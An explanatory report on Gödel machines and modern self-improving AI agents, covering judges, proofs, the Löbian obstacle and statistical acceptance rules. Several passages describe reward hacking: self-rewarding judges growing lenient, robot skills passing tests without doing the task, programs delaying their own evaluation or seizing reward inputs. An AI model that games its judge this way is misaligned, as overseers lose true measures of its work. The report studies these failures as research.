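# Gödel machines and self-improving agents: can they improve reliably without a stable judge?

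## What a self-improving agent is and why it needs a judge

A self-improving agent is a computer program that changes itself and keeps the changes that count as improvements. The best-known theoretical version is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will be an improvement. Its present-day successors, which are working systems built on language models, replace the proof with a test. They run the changed version, score it, and keep it if the score is good enough.

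A self-improving agent needs something to decide what counts as an improvement. This report calls it the judge, though papers often say "evaluator". The judge may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a person or another model. The agent can only be as reliable as its judge, which raises the question of what happens when the judge gives only rough estimates or changes along with the agent.

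### One turn of the loop

All these systems propose a change to themselves, judge it, keep or discard it, and then repeat the cycle from whatever they kept. The goal is usually called recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as an AI system taking part in modifying itself, retaining the modifications, and using the revised system for later work and further improvement. A chatbot that corrects a draft answer does not qualify, because it does not retain the correction for the next task.

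A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a language model running in a loop, in which it observes something (a file, an error message) and takes an action such as running code, until it reaches a stopping condition. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this possible, including the prompts, the tools, the memory and the code that decides what happens next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

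Suppose a coding agent's prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model before every task, is one line long: "Fix the bug in these files." The judge is a benchmark of 50 broken programs, each with tests that a correct repair will pass. The agent repairs 30. It finds in the logs of its failures that it often edited code without first reproducing the bug, so it adds an instruction to its prompt to reproduce the bug first. The new version repairs 36, so it replaces the old one. Its next edit, a long checklist, lowers the score to 31, and the loop discards that edit.

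A rise from 30 to 36 may be luck. Suppose the edits do nothing, and each of the 50 tasks has a 60 per cent chance of success. Scores will then average 30 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 3.5$, and a useless edit will reach 36 or more about 5 per cent of the time. If the loop tries twenty useless edits, the chance that at least one reaches 36 is about two in three. So even if every score is correct, a loop that tries many edits will still keep some that scored well by chance.

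This is the main reason researchers divide their tasks into splits. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that improves agents and judges together, uses the standard arrangement. The meta-agent, which writes the edits, has access to results only from the training split. Scores on a separate validation split decide which versions survive. The researchers use a third split, the held-out test, only after the search, to score the chosen agent. If the 36 was luck, the agent's score should fall back to about 60 per cent on the held-out test.

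### What changes, and what gets better

The agent in the example edited its prompt, but it could have changed the model itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes an agent at time $t$ as a pair $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold. Changing the weights is slow and expensive, and it affects all of the model's behaviour. Changing the scaffold is quicker and easier to undo, and a person can read the edit. Most current self-improving agents change only the scaffold.

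A second distinction, which is easier to miss, is between getting better at a task and getting better at improving oneself. Even if the agent in the example became better at repairing programs, we can't tell from its score whether it also became better at editing its own prompt. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to growth in its performance on tasks. The two abilities plausibly overlap for a coding agent, since rewriting its own scaffold is itself a coding job. The overlap is much less obvious for an agent that marks mathematics papers.

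To test whether a meta-agent has become better at improving agents, one can give an earlier and a later version of it the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, and their audit of the literature found it to be rare. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget. Most published evidence therefore concerns better agents and leaves open whether those agents became better at improving.

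### What "reliably" means

For a self-improving agent to improve reliably, its gains should persist on held-out tasks, recur when the whole process is rerun, and be gains in what the judge was meant to measure. In practice, agents sometimes meet some of these requirements but not others.

A held-out test is more demanding when its tasks are new to the agent. The benchmark *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) uses games because a program can generate new instances at a controlled difficulty. It builds the held-out pool first, then rejects any new practice task that duplicates one in the pool. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) also includes held-out tasks from a harder regime than the one the agent practised on, to test whether the improvement transfers.

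Repetition means restarting the loop from the original agent. Running the finished agent several times shows how much that agent's results vary, but not whether a second search would have found anything as good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that among 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60 per cent reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22 per cent evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop. In a random sample that a human coded independently, the figures were 45 and 14 per cent. Many of the improvements in this literature may be repeatable, but for most of them nobody has reported the reruns needed to show it.

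The last requirement is the hardest to check, because a held-out test does not help if the same faulty judge marks it. If a judge gives extra credit for long answers, an agent that learns to write at length will score higher on both the validation tasks and the held-out ones. The check needs a grader that does not share the judge's errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, did not change. In a robotics study they also cite, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without any intent on the system's part, because selection on a flawed score is enough to cause it.

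### Fixed, anchored and unanchored judges

The question of whether agents need a stable judge has two meanings, because a "stable" judge can be one that doesn't change or one that is tied to something that doesn't change.

A fixed judge, such as the 50 broken programs and their tests, stays the same for the whole run. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, two experimental coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, use coding benchmarks as fixed judges.

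An anchored judge may change during the run, but it is checked against fixed outside data. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses such a judge for mathematical proofs. One agent writes proofs and a model-based grader marks them. From time to time the system considers new graders, and a new one takes over only if it scores better than the current grader against the anchor, a fixed set of human marks on Olympiad proofs.

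An unanchored judge changes with the agent, and nothing outside the loop checks it. The clearest example is a self-rewarding language model, which answers questions, grades its own answers and trains on the grades. Training therefore changes both how the model answers and how it grades. If the scores rise, the answers may have improved or the grading may have become more lenient, and the scores alone don't show which.

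A fixed judge can still be a bad one. A benchmark with bad tests will reward bad repairs for as long as the search runs, and an anchor can be too small or cover only part of what matters. Fixed judges are also not always available. Iacob and colleagues point out that there are benchmarks for reviewing scientific papers and grading proofs, where verdicts can be compared with human ones, but no direct benchmarks for writing papers or proofs. This is one reason to let a judge change. Another is that agents eventually get nearly everything right on a static benchmark, after which its scores no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones.

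In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu mainly distinguish systems that improve against a fixed, external judge from systems that also modify the criteria for improvement and have no fixed anchor. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected concern the first kind. Systems with anchored judges fall awkwardly between the two, and much of what is interesting in the recent work involves them.

### From speculation to language-model agents

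The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at every such activity would design better machines, which could in turn produce better designers. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided "the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Vinge (1993) quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good gave no algorithm and, in this passage, did not say how a machine would establish that a new design was better.

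Early programs left the judging to people. EURISKO, which the American researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could rewrite and test. Schmidhuber objected that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), starts from the idea that every problem poses at least two tasks, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. His proposals included an evolutionary search over programs that he applied to the search method itself, then to the method for improving that method, and so on. In a September 2026 note, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) describes these as the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, though this is his own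 account of who came first. He was more modest in the thesis abstract, where he wrote that his few experiments, on a small self-extending language, could not show concrete cases of self-reference, and that the available computers were clearly too weak. Both statements can be true, since he could have specified the algorithms without being able to demonstrate them.

The demonstration came in the 1990s, with what he called self-modifying policies. A policy here is a table of probabilities that governs which instruction the program executes next, and some of the instructions alter the table. The program can therefore change how it behaves, including how it goes about changing itself. What stops it from wrecking itself is the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*,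 set out in detail. Before each change the program saves the old values on a stack. At certain moments it looks back over its saved checkpoints and asks whether reward has come in faster since each one than since the one before. With $R(t)$ for the total reward up to time $t$, and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ for the checkpoints still on the stack, it enforces

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots$$

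and it undoes changes, most recent first, until the inequalities hold.

Suppose a program has earned 100 units of reward by time 1,000, or 0.10 per step. It had 40 units at a checkpoint at time 600, so it has earned 60 in the 400 steps since, or 0.15 per step. It had 75 units at a second checkpoint at time 800, so it has earned 25 in the last 200 steps, or 0.125 per step. Because its average reward since time 800 is lower than its average since time 600, the program restores the policy it had at time 800. It keeps the changes it made between 600 and 800, at least until the next check.

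In one experiment, the program had to compute a series of harder and harder formulas, from $x+y$ up to $(x+y-z)^8$. It mastered the last one after about $10^8$ trials, where random search would have needed about $10^{17}$. It modified itself about 500,000 times, but only about 200 of those modifications were still in force at the end. In another experiment, two such programs had to fetch keys and open doors for each other. The time they needed fell from 300,000 steps per trial to 5,000, according to slides by Schmidhuber (2017).

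The judge in these experiments was a fixed rule applied to reward from outside the program, and it had two weaknesses. First, the program ran only once, so the evidence for any change came from a single stretch of experience, and the rule assumed that what had helped so far would keep helping. Second, the program's own instructions could influence when the next check took place. Schmidhuber and colleagues wanted this, because nobody knows in advance how long a good change takes to increase reward, but they noted that a program could use it to delay evaluation for a while. They did not claim that reward would keep rising in every environment, and they said that no other method could guarantee this either.

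The Gödel machine of 2003 replaced this backward look with a proof about the future. Such proofs are very hard to find for real programs, and later systems went back to measurement. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the line from STOP, which improves an optimisation procedure, through Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own logic, to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps a growing collection of coding agents. Promptbreeder, which closely resembles the toy example above, evolves both prompts and the prompts that tell it how to vary them.

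Language models made this practical because they can propose sensible changes. Ren and colleagues explain that older systems had to search through something like machine code or raw network weights, where almost every random change is useless. A language model can instead read a failure log and suggest an edit in words. The field has grown quickly as a result. Of the papers Chen, Wang and Qu collected for 2024 to 2026, 74 per cent appeared in 2026. They also report that models that train on their own output improve where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where it cannot.

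## The Gödel machine, which accepts only proven improvements

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes in detail a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The rewrite can change any part of the code, and the proof must cover the rest of the program's lifetime. The machine proves statements about itself, so it is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

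Schmidhuber preferred proofs to tests for a practical reason. A machine with a single life would have to run a program for that whole life to measure the program's total reward, so it could test only one program. If the machine can find a proof of which of two programs will get more reward, it can choose between them in a small fraction of that time.

### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs for a lifetime of $T$ steps. Its state $s(t)$ at step $t$ is everything in its memory, including its software $p$. The machine receives inputs from an environment and sends outputs back.

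The initial software has two parts. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards by trial and error. The proof searcher runs alongside it. It generates candidate replacement programs, which Schmidhuber calls switchprogs, and looks for a proof that handing control to one of them would be worthwhile.

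To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the memory. Initial-state axioms record what the memory held at the start, including the software itself. The software can contain this description of itself without circularity, just as a program can be written to print its own source code. Environment axioms state what the designer assumes about the world, such as that it is fully predictable or only that it follows some computable probability distribution.

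Other axioms assign costs to instructions and actions, and rewards to certain inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Finally, a utility axiom states the overall goal, which is typically the expected future reward:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

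Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward that arrives at step $\tau$, and the sum runs from the present step to the end of the machine's lifetime. $E_\mu$ is the average over possible outcomes, given the machine's state $s$ and the environment's state $Env$, when the environment follows the probability distribution $\mu$. $\mu$ itself can be unknown, but the machine must have a set of distributions that contains it. A designer can choose a different formula, such as one based on the worst case.

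The searcher builds its proofs with a few built-in instructions. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or delete a theorem to free memory. Because these instructions allow only valid steps, an incorrect theorem cannot get into a proof, and checking a finished proof is trivial. Another instruction records the current contents of part of the memory as a theorem with a timestamp. If the machine has already run a program and stored the output, it can use that output in a proof without deriving it from the axioms. The machine can therefore use its experience in proofs, although the axioms still determine what follows from that experience.

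### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a bit of memory that controls whether the candidate takes over, and $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". In words, switching to the candidate at time $t_1$ will yield more utility than continuing to run the current software. $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. If enough time remains before $t_1$, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to the candidate. The candidate can then rewrite everything except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves.

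The right-hand side is the value of continuing to search, not of keeping the present software for good. The present software includes the searcher, which may later find another candidate, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the search would find.

### Global optimality and the missing tower of meta-levels

The coding agent in the earlier example kept any edit that scored higher than the current version. Such a search can get stuck with a modest improvement that blocks a larger one. According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a Gödel machine avoids this. If the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not lead to a contradiction, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

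If a better candidate would turn up soon enough to be worth the wait, continuing to search would have a higher value than switching now, and the target theorem would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements, the machine could not have proved that theorem.

The same comparison removes the need for a hierarchy of meta-levels like the one in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. Schmidhuber describes all the meta-levels as "collapsed into one". The left-hand side of the target theorem already counts everything that happens after the switch, including later rewrites. A change that earned a little more in the short term but damaged the machine's ability to improve itself would have a low value on that side, so it would fail the comparison.

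"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the theorem compares a switch only with what this particular searcher would find if it kept searching. If a far better program exists but the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find it, that program adds nothing to the value of waiting. Schmidhuber states this qualification himself, and it matters for interpreting his September 2026 note, which describes the Gödel machine as "mathematically optimal" self-improvement.

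The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem. It would then run its initial solver for its whole lifetime, while using part of its computing time on a search that finds nothing. Even when a search would succeed, the theorem gives no bound on how long it will take.

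The theorem also cannot guarantee that the axioms are true. Schmidhuber assumes they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If the machine has an axiom that pressing a lever always produces a reward, and the lever later jams, the machine may validly prove that it should spend the rest of its lifetime pressing the lever.

### A rewrite that repays its cost

Schmidhuber mentions a lever-pressing task as a case where the proof would be easy. An example with invented numbers shows what such a proof has to cover. A machine lives for 1,000,000 steps and earns one unit of reward for each press of a lever. Its initial solver presses once every 10 steps because it wastes half its time rereading a sensor. According to the hardware axioms, each press takes 5 steps, and any rewrite takes at least 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. The candidate rewrite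 takes 100 steps to install and replaces all the software, including the proof searcher, with a loop that presses once every 5 steps.

The searcher completes its proof at around step 200,000 and sets $t_1$ to 201,000, when 799,000 steps remain. Switching then earns $(799{,}000-100)/5 = 159{,}780$ units, compared with 79,900 for never switching.

The proof must also rule out waiting for something better. Whatever the searcher finds later, the machine would press at the old rate until then, lose at least 100 steps to the rewrite, and press at most once every 5 steps afterwards. Waiting $w$ steps therefore lowers the total by at least $w/10$ units. A wait of 10,000 steps would reduce it to at most 158,780. This bound shows that the candidate beats every alternative without checking them one by one.

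The rewrite would not be worthwhile with 200 steps or fewer remaining, because the faster loop could not make up for the 100 steps lost to installing it. The target theorem would then be false, and the machine would continue unchanged. The machine also forgoes earnings while it searches. In its first 201,000 steps it earned 20,100 units, half of what the faster loop would have earned.

The machine only has to prove which option is better, not calculate these totals. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Making the change takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without knowing the exact gain.

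The lever machine deletes its proof searcher, which is the right choice because no program could press the lever any faster. *2006* (2007), a retrospective on 75 years of AI research, points out that global optimality extends even to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

### Where the judge sits

The judge in a Gödel machine consists of the proof checker and the axioms that define utility. Both are part of the software, so the machine can in principle rewrite them. But it must first prove that the rewrite is better according to the current utility function.

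Suppose a candidate rewrite would replace the utility function with one that awards a billion units for doing nothing. After the switch, the machine would do nothing and record an enormous utility. But the machine evaluates the switch with its current function, under which doing nothing earns very little, so the target theorem is false and the switch does not happen. A self-rewarding language model has no comparable safeguard, because it does not use its earlier grading standard to decide whether to accept the new one.

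The Gödel machine's judge can therefore change completely, but each version must be justified by the one before it, back to the axioms that the designer wrote. This gives the judge an unusual kind of stability, since it is neither fixed nor anchored.

This keeps the standard stable but doesn't make it a good one. In Schmidhuber's example, reward depends on two input bits. If the machine could set those bits without doing the task, that would count as success under the axioms, and the machine might prove that it should do so. Schmidhuber also describes "uninteresting environments" in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, and may delete most of its software to do it faster. An agent whose utility isn't defined by axioms must also decide whether to keep its current utility.

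### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic and has axioms a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them. A Gödel machine would then have to ignore that rewrite, even with unlimited computing power.

Suppose a faster subroutine gives correct answers only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is true but does not follow from the machine's axioms, the machine can never prove that the subroutine is always correct.

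Schmidhuber replies that a machine with a finite life deals with a limited number of events. It needs to prove only that the subroutine works for the even numbers it will encounter, and it could in principle check them all. But checking might take longer than the machine has, so the limit that matters for a real machine is what it can prove with the time and memory available.

He also argues that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes they have tested but not proved, and language-model agents now do the same.

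A better defence is that the machine can reason about probabilities. It only has to prove that a change has higher expected utility given what it has observed, not that the change will work. This requires axioms relating past observations to future rewards, which the designer has to supply at the start. That may be easy in a simple setting, but in an open-ended one the designer has to put much of what a test would reveal into the assumptions before the machine can draw any conclusion from the test.

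Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. It doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and choose the route later. The example uses a relaxed target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which allows any change that provably does not make things worse.

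### The cost of finding a proof

The initial searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of listing proofs one by one, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. Each new phase doubles the time limit for techniques already under test and adds less probable ones.

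If some technique $w$ would find the proof in $f(k)$ steps, where $k$ measures the difficulty of the task, the search takes at most about $f(k)/P(w)$ steps. Since $P(w)$ does not depend on $k$, the search is as fast as the best technique up to a constant factor, a property called asymptotic optimality.

The constant can be enormous. Take a programming language with 32 instructions, all equally likely, and a proof technique 20 instructions long. The technique's probability is $32^{-20} = 2^{-100}$, so the search may need about $10^{30}$ steps for every step the technique takes. At a billion steps per second, that is about 40 trillion years.

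Schmidhuber knew about such constants. The closest earlier design, Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), also looks for programs that come with proofs about their own future reward, but its proof searcher is hardwired, so it can never improve. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown of such systems at far more than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can rewrite a slow searcher, and the searcher can also reuse techniques that produced earlier proofs.

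Both remedies help only after the slow searcher has found the machine's first useful proof. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

Zhang, then a doctoral student at Toronto, called the proof searcher "the crucially hard component". He reasoned that if a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general intelligence. His argument suggests that the design leaves most of the difficulty in the proof searcher. It doesn't undermine the optimality theorem, which is about what happens once the machine has a proof.

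### Attempts to build one

The most serious attempts to implement a Gödel machine came from Schmidhuber's laboratory. He and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher there, presented a poster, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011), and published a chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in 2012.

Interviewed in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink described his design at the time. It had a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divided computing time between them, and the searcher could modify all three. To run it, he had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source, variables and record of unfinished function calls. Sleight divides a computation into very small blocks and can interrupt it between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer,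 this gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself.

He also had to avoid an infinite regress. If every interpreter is a program run by another interpreter, a system with access to all of its own workings seems to need an endless tower of them. Sleight uses a single interpreter and keeps the states of the others on a stack, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". The program "goes up" a level by taking a state off the stack and "goes down" by putting one on.

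He considered the problem of giving a program this kind of access to itself solved, but the proofs still posed difficulties. He was still working on how to describe the system's rules of operation inside a program that the system itself runs. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the thing they reason about does not change. Here they would have to reason about running code that included the prover itself.

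Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that someone could start a Gödel machine and simply wait for it to improve. He was also working on a different architecture and thought developers might have to teach, test and correct such systems as they grew.

No one has since fully implemented the Gödel machine, and The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes the required proofs as nearly impossible to implement. The article is about the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is linked to the original design by a theorem about estimating a version's long-term value.

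### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink mentioned another possible hurdle, which would remain even with a very fast theorem prover. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies it in a simplified agent. The agent has a default action, but a component it does not fully trust can suggest another, along with a proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. The agent follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default action.

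Now suppose that this agent is considering whether to replace itself with a successor of the same kind, perhaps one with a better source of suggestions. Both check their proofs in the same formal theory, $T$. The agent must prove that the successor will act well. It can't examine the successor's decisions individually, because they depend on proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. It needs a general argument:

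1. The successor will either take its default action or take one that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor will always do at least as well as its default action.

The agent can confirm the first statement by reading the successor's code. The second is the problem. For the argument to go through, $T$ must be able to prove, for the relevant statements $\varphi$,

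$$\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

where $\Box_T\varphi$ means "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Let $\varphi$ be the statement $0=1$. Since $0=1$ is false, the formula now says that $T$ does not prove $0=1$, which means that $T$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. So if $T$ could prove the formula for every $\varphi$, it would be inconsistent, and its proofs would be worthless.

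Trusting $T$ only on statements about which action is better does not avoid this problem. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when $T$ can already prove $\varphi$. To trust its successor's future proofs even in this limited way, the agent would already need to be able to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. A mathematician who uses $T$ may be confident that its theorems are true, but that confidence does not come from a proof in $T$.

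Fallenstein and Soares apply the argument to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same theory. It also has difficulty with the other side of the target theorem, the value of continuing as it is. Because it cannot prove its own theory consistent, it cannot rule out that a contradiction will later let it "prove" that some switch is worthwhile, and that this switch will happen to be the best one possible. In that case continuing would be the better option, so the machine cannot show that switching now is strictly better.

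The lever machine avoids both difficulties. Its new program is a fixed loop that will never act on another proof, so it doesn't need to trust future proofs. The hardware axioms limit how fast any program can press the lever, which also limits the value of continuing, even if the theory is inconsistent. The obstacle matters for the more interesting rewrites, which produce a successor that will keep improving itself.

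Schmidhuber had anticipated a related question about what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking all later changes into account. He is right about what such a proof would establish, but Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the machine could ever find one. They show that the natural proof fails, but not that no proof exists. Their result still suggests that a Gödel machine might reject many rewrites that a person would consider obviously safe.

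### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy, adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are trustworthy, makes the theory inconsistent and leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares show the second problem with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, but it doesn't matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

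An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this reasoning because it cannot assume that its later self's proofs are true, so it presses the button. The restriction that prevents this mistake also blocks harmless rewrites, so any way around the obstacle has to allow those rewrites and still prevent the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a sequence of theories that starts with ZFC as $T_0$. Each $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ with an added axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can no longer approve a successor in this way. Starting higher would allow more rewrites, but each successor would still use a weaker theory than its predecessor.

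Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory $T_n$ can trust the next one, $T_{n+1}$, on a limited class of statements, those of the form "some checkable property holds at every point in time". An example is "for every $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world by time $\ell$". If such a statement is false, it has a counterexample at some particular time, which $T_{n+1}$ can verify by calculation. If $T_{n+1}$ also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent. So $T_n$ only has to prove that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, and Fallenstein constructed the sequence so that it does.

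Fallenstein and Soares show how to express a comparison of utilities in this restricted form, provided that the utility is computable and later rewards count for less. An agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites. They proved this for their simplified agent but could not extend it to the Gödel machine, and they considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. *Vingean Reflection*, also by Fallenstein and Soares, treats this problem as part of the larger question of how an agent can reason reliably about much more intelligent future versions of itself.

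Replacing proofs with probabilities does not settle whether a Gödel machine can trust its successor's reasoning. Schmidhuber suggested that a probabilistic Gödel machine would avoid some problems of consistency, since an unexpected observation does not contradict a prediction that is only probably true. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein later found that this system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

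*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a more recent, informal research note, considers an agent that chooses actions by expected utility and can only estimate its future best choices. ("Tiling" means that an agent approves successors of its own kind.) In the note's derivation, an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the estimate adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error in the final result, so errors do not multiply. The derivation does not guarantee tiling. That would require the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learned, uniformly over all the self-modifications it might make.

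## Theory of self-change when improvement can only be estimated

An agent that accepts changes based on scores instead of proofs can go wrong in ways that a Gödel machine cannot. Scores vary by chance, so a useless change may look like a good one. A score may also measure something other than what the designer wanted, and some agents can change how the score is calculated. Researchers have studied these problems with separate mathematical models, and most of the resulting guarantees require some part of the process to stay fixed.

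### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search tries 100 edits to an agent that passes half of its tasks, and none of the edits has any effect. If each edited version is scored on 50 tasks, the pass rates will average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the highest-scoring edit will show a pass rate of roughly 68 per cent, an apparent gain of about 18 points that is due entirely to chance.

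If the search keeps 68 per cent as the figure to beat, it will reject most of the useful edits. An edit that raised the true pass rate to 60 per cent would have only about a one in ten chance of scoring above 34 out of 50. If the search instead rescores the current version before each round, the figure falls back to about 50 per cent, and another useless edit can appear to gain 18 points. After three such rounds, the logged gains would total 54 points.

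Useless edits do no damage, but the search can also accept harmful ones. Suppose every edit lowers the true pass rate by 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 100 edits will still appear to beat the current version by about 15 points, so the search will accept it. After ten such rounds, the agent's true pass rate will have fallen from 50 to 30 per cent.

A held-out test should show whether the winner was lucky, but a single test is still noisy. A useless edit will pass 28 or more of 50 new tasks about a quarter of the time. If the search reuses these tasks to choose among many winners, it will start to select for luck on them too.

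In practice, scores can rise much more on the tasks used for selection than on other tasks. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) describes a search over scaffolds that gained up to 14.1 points on its selection tasks but at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks, even though it limited how many edits a candidate could combine and screened out edits that looked specific to one benchmark. Noise may not explain the whole difference, because an edit can be a real improvement on one kind of task and do nothing for another.

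Nguyen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, found that strict selection on held-out tasks kept a self-improving agent from doing significantly worse than its starting version on any benchmark. When the changes did not help, the system went back to the original agent. A rival method with no such check scored 0.14 on an online shopping benchmark where a basic agent scored 0.43.

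### A statistical Gödel machine

A more careful search could compute a confidence bound, the smallest gain that is reasonably consistent with the results, and accept an edit only if that bound is above zero. But if each test has a 5 per cent error rate, at least one of 100 useless edits will almost certainly pass. To be reliable, the search must limit its errors over the whole run.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose an acceptance rule with such a limit. Their system has an error budget $\delta$, say 5 per cent, and it spends part of the budget every time it opens a test, even if the edit fails. In one of their schedules, attempt number $k$ has an error rate of

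$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

The first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second about 0.8 per cent and the tenth about 0.05 per cent. These rates never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many attempts the system makes.

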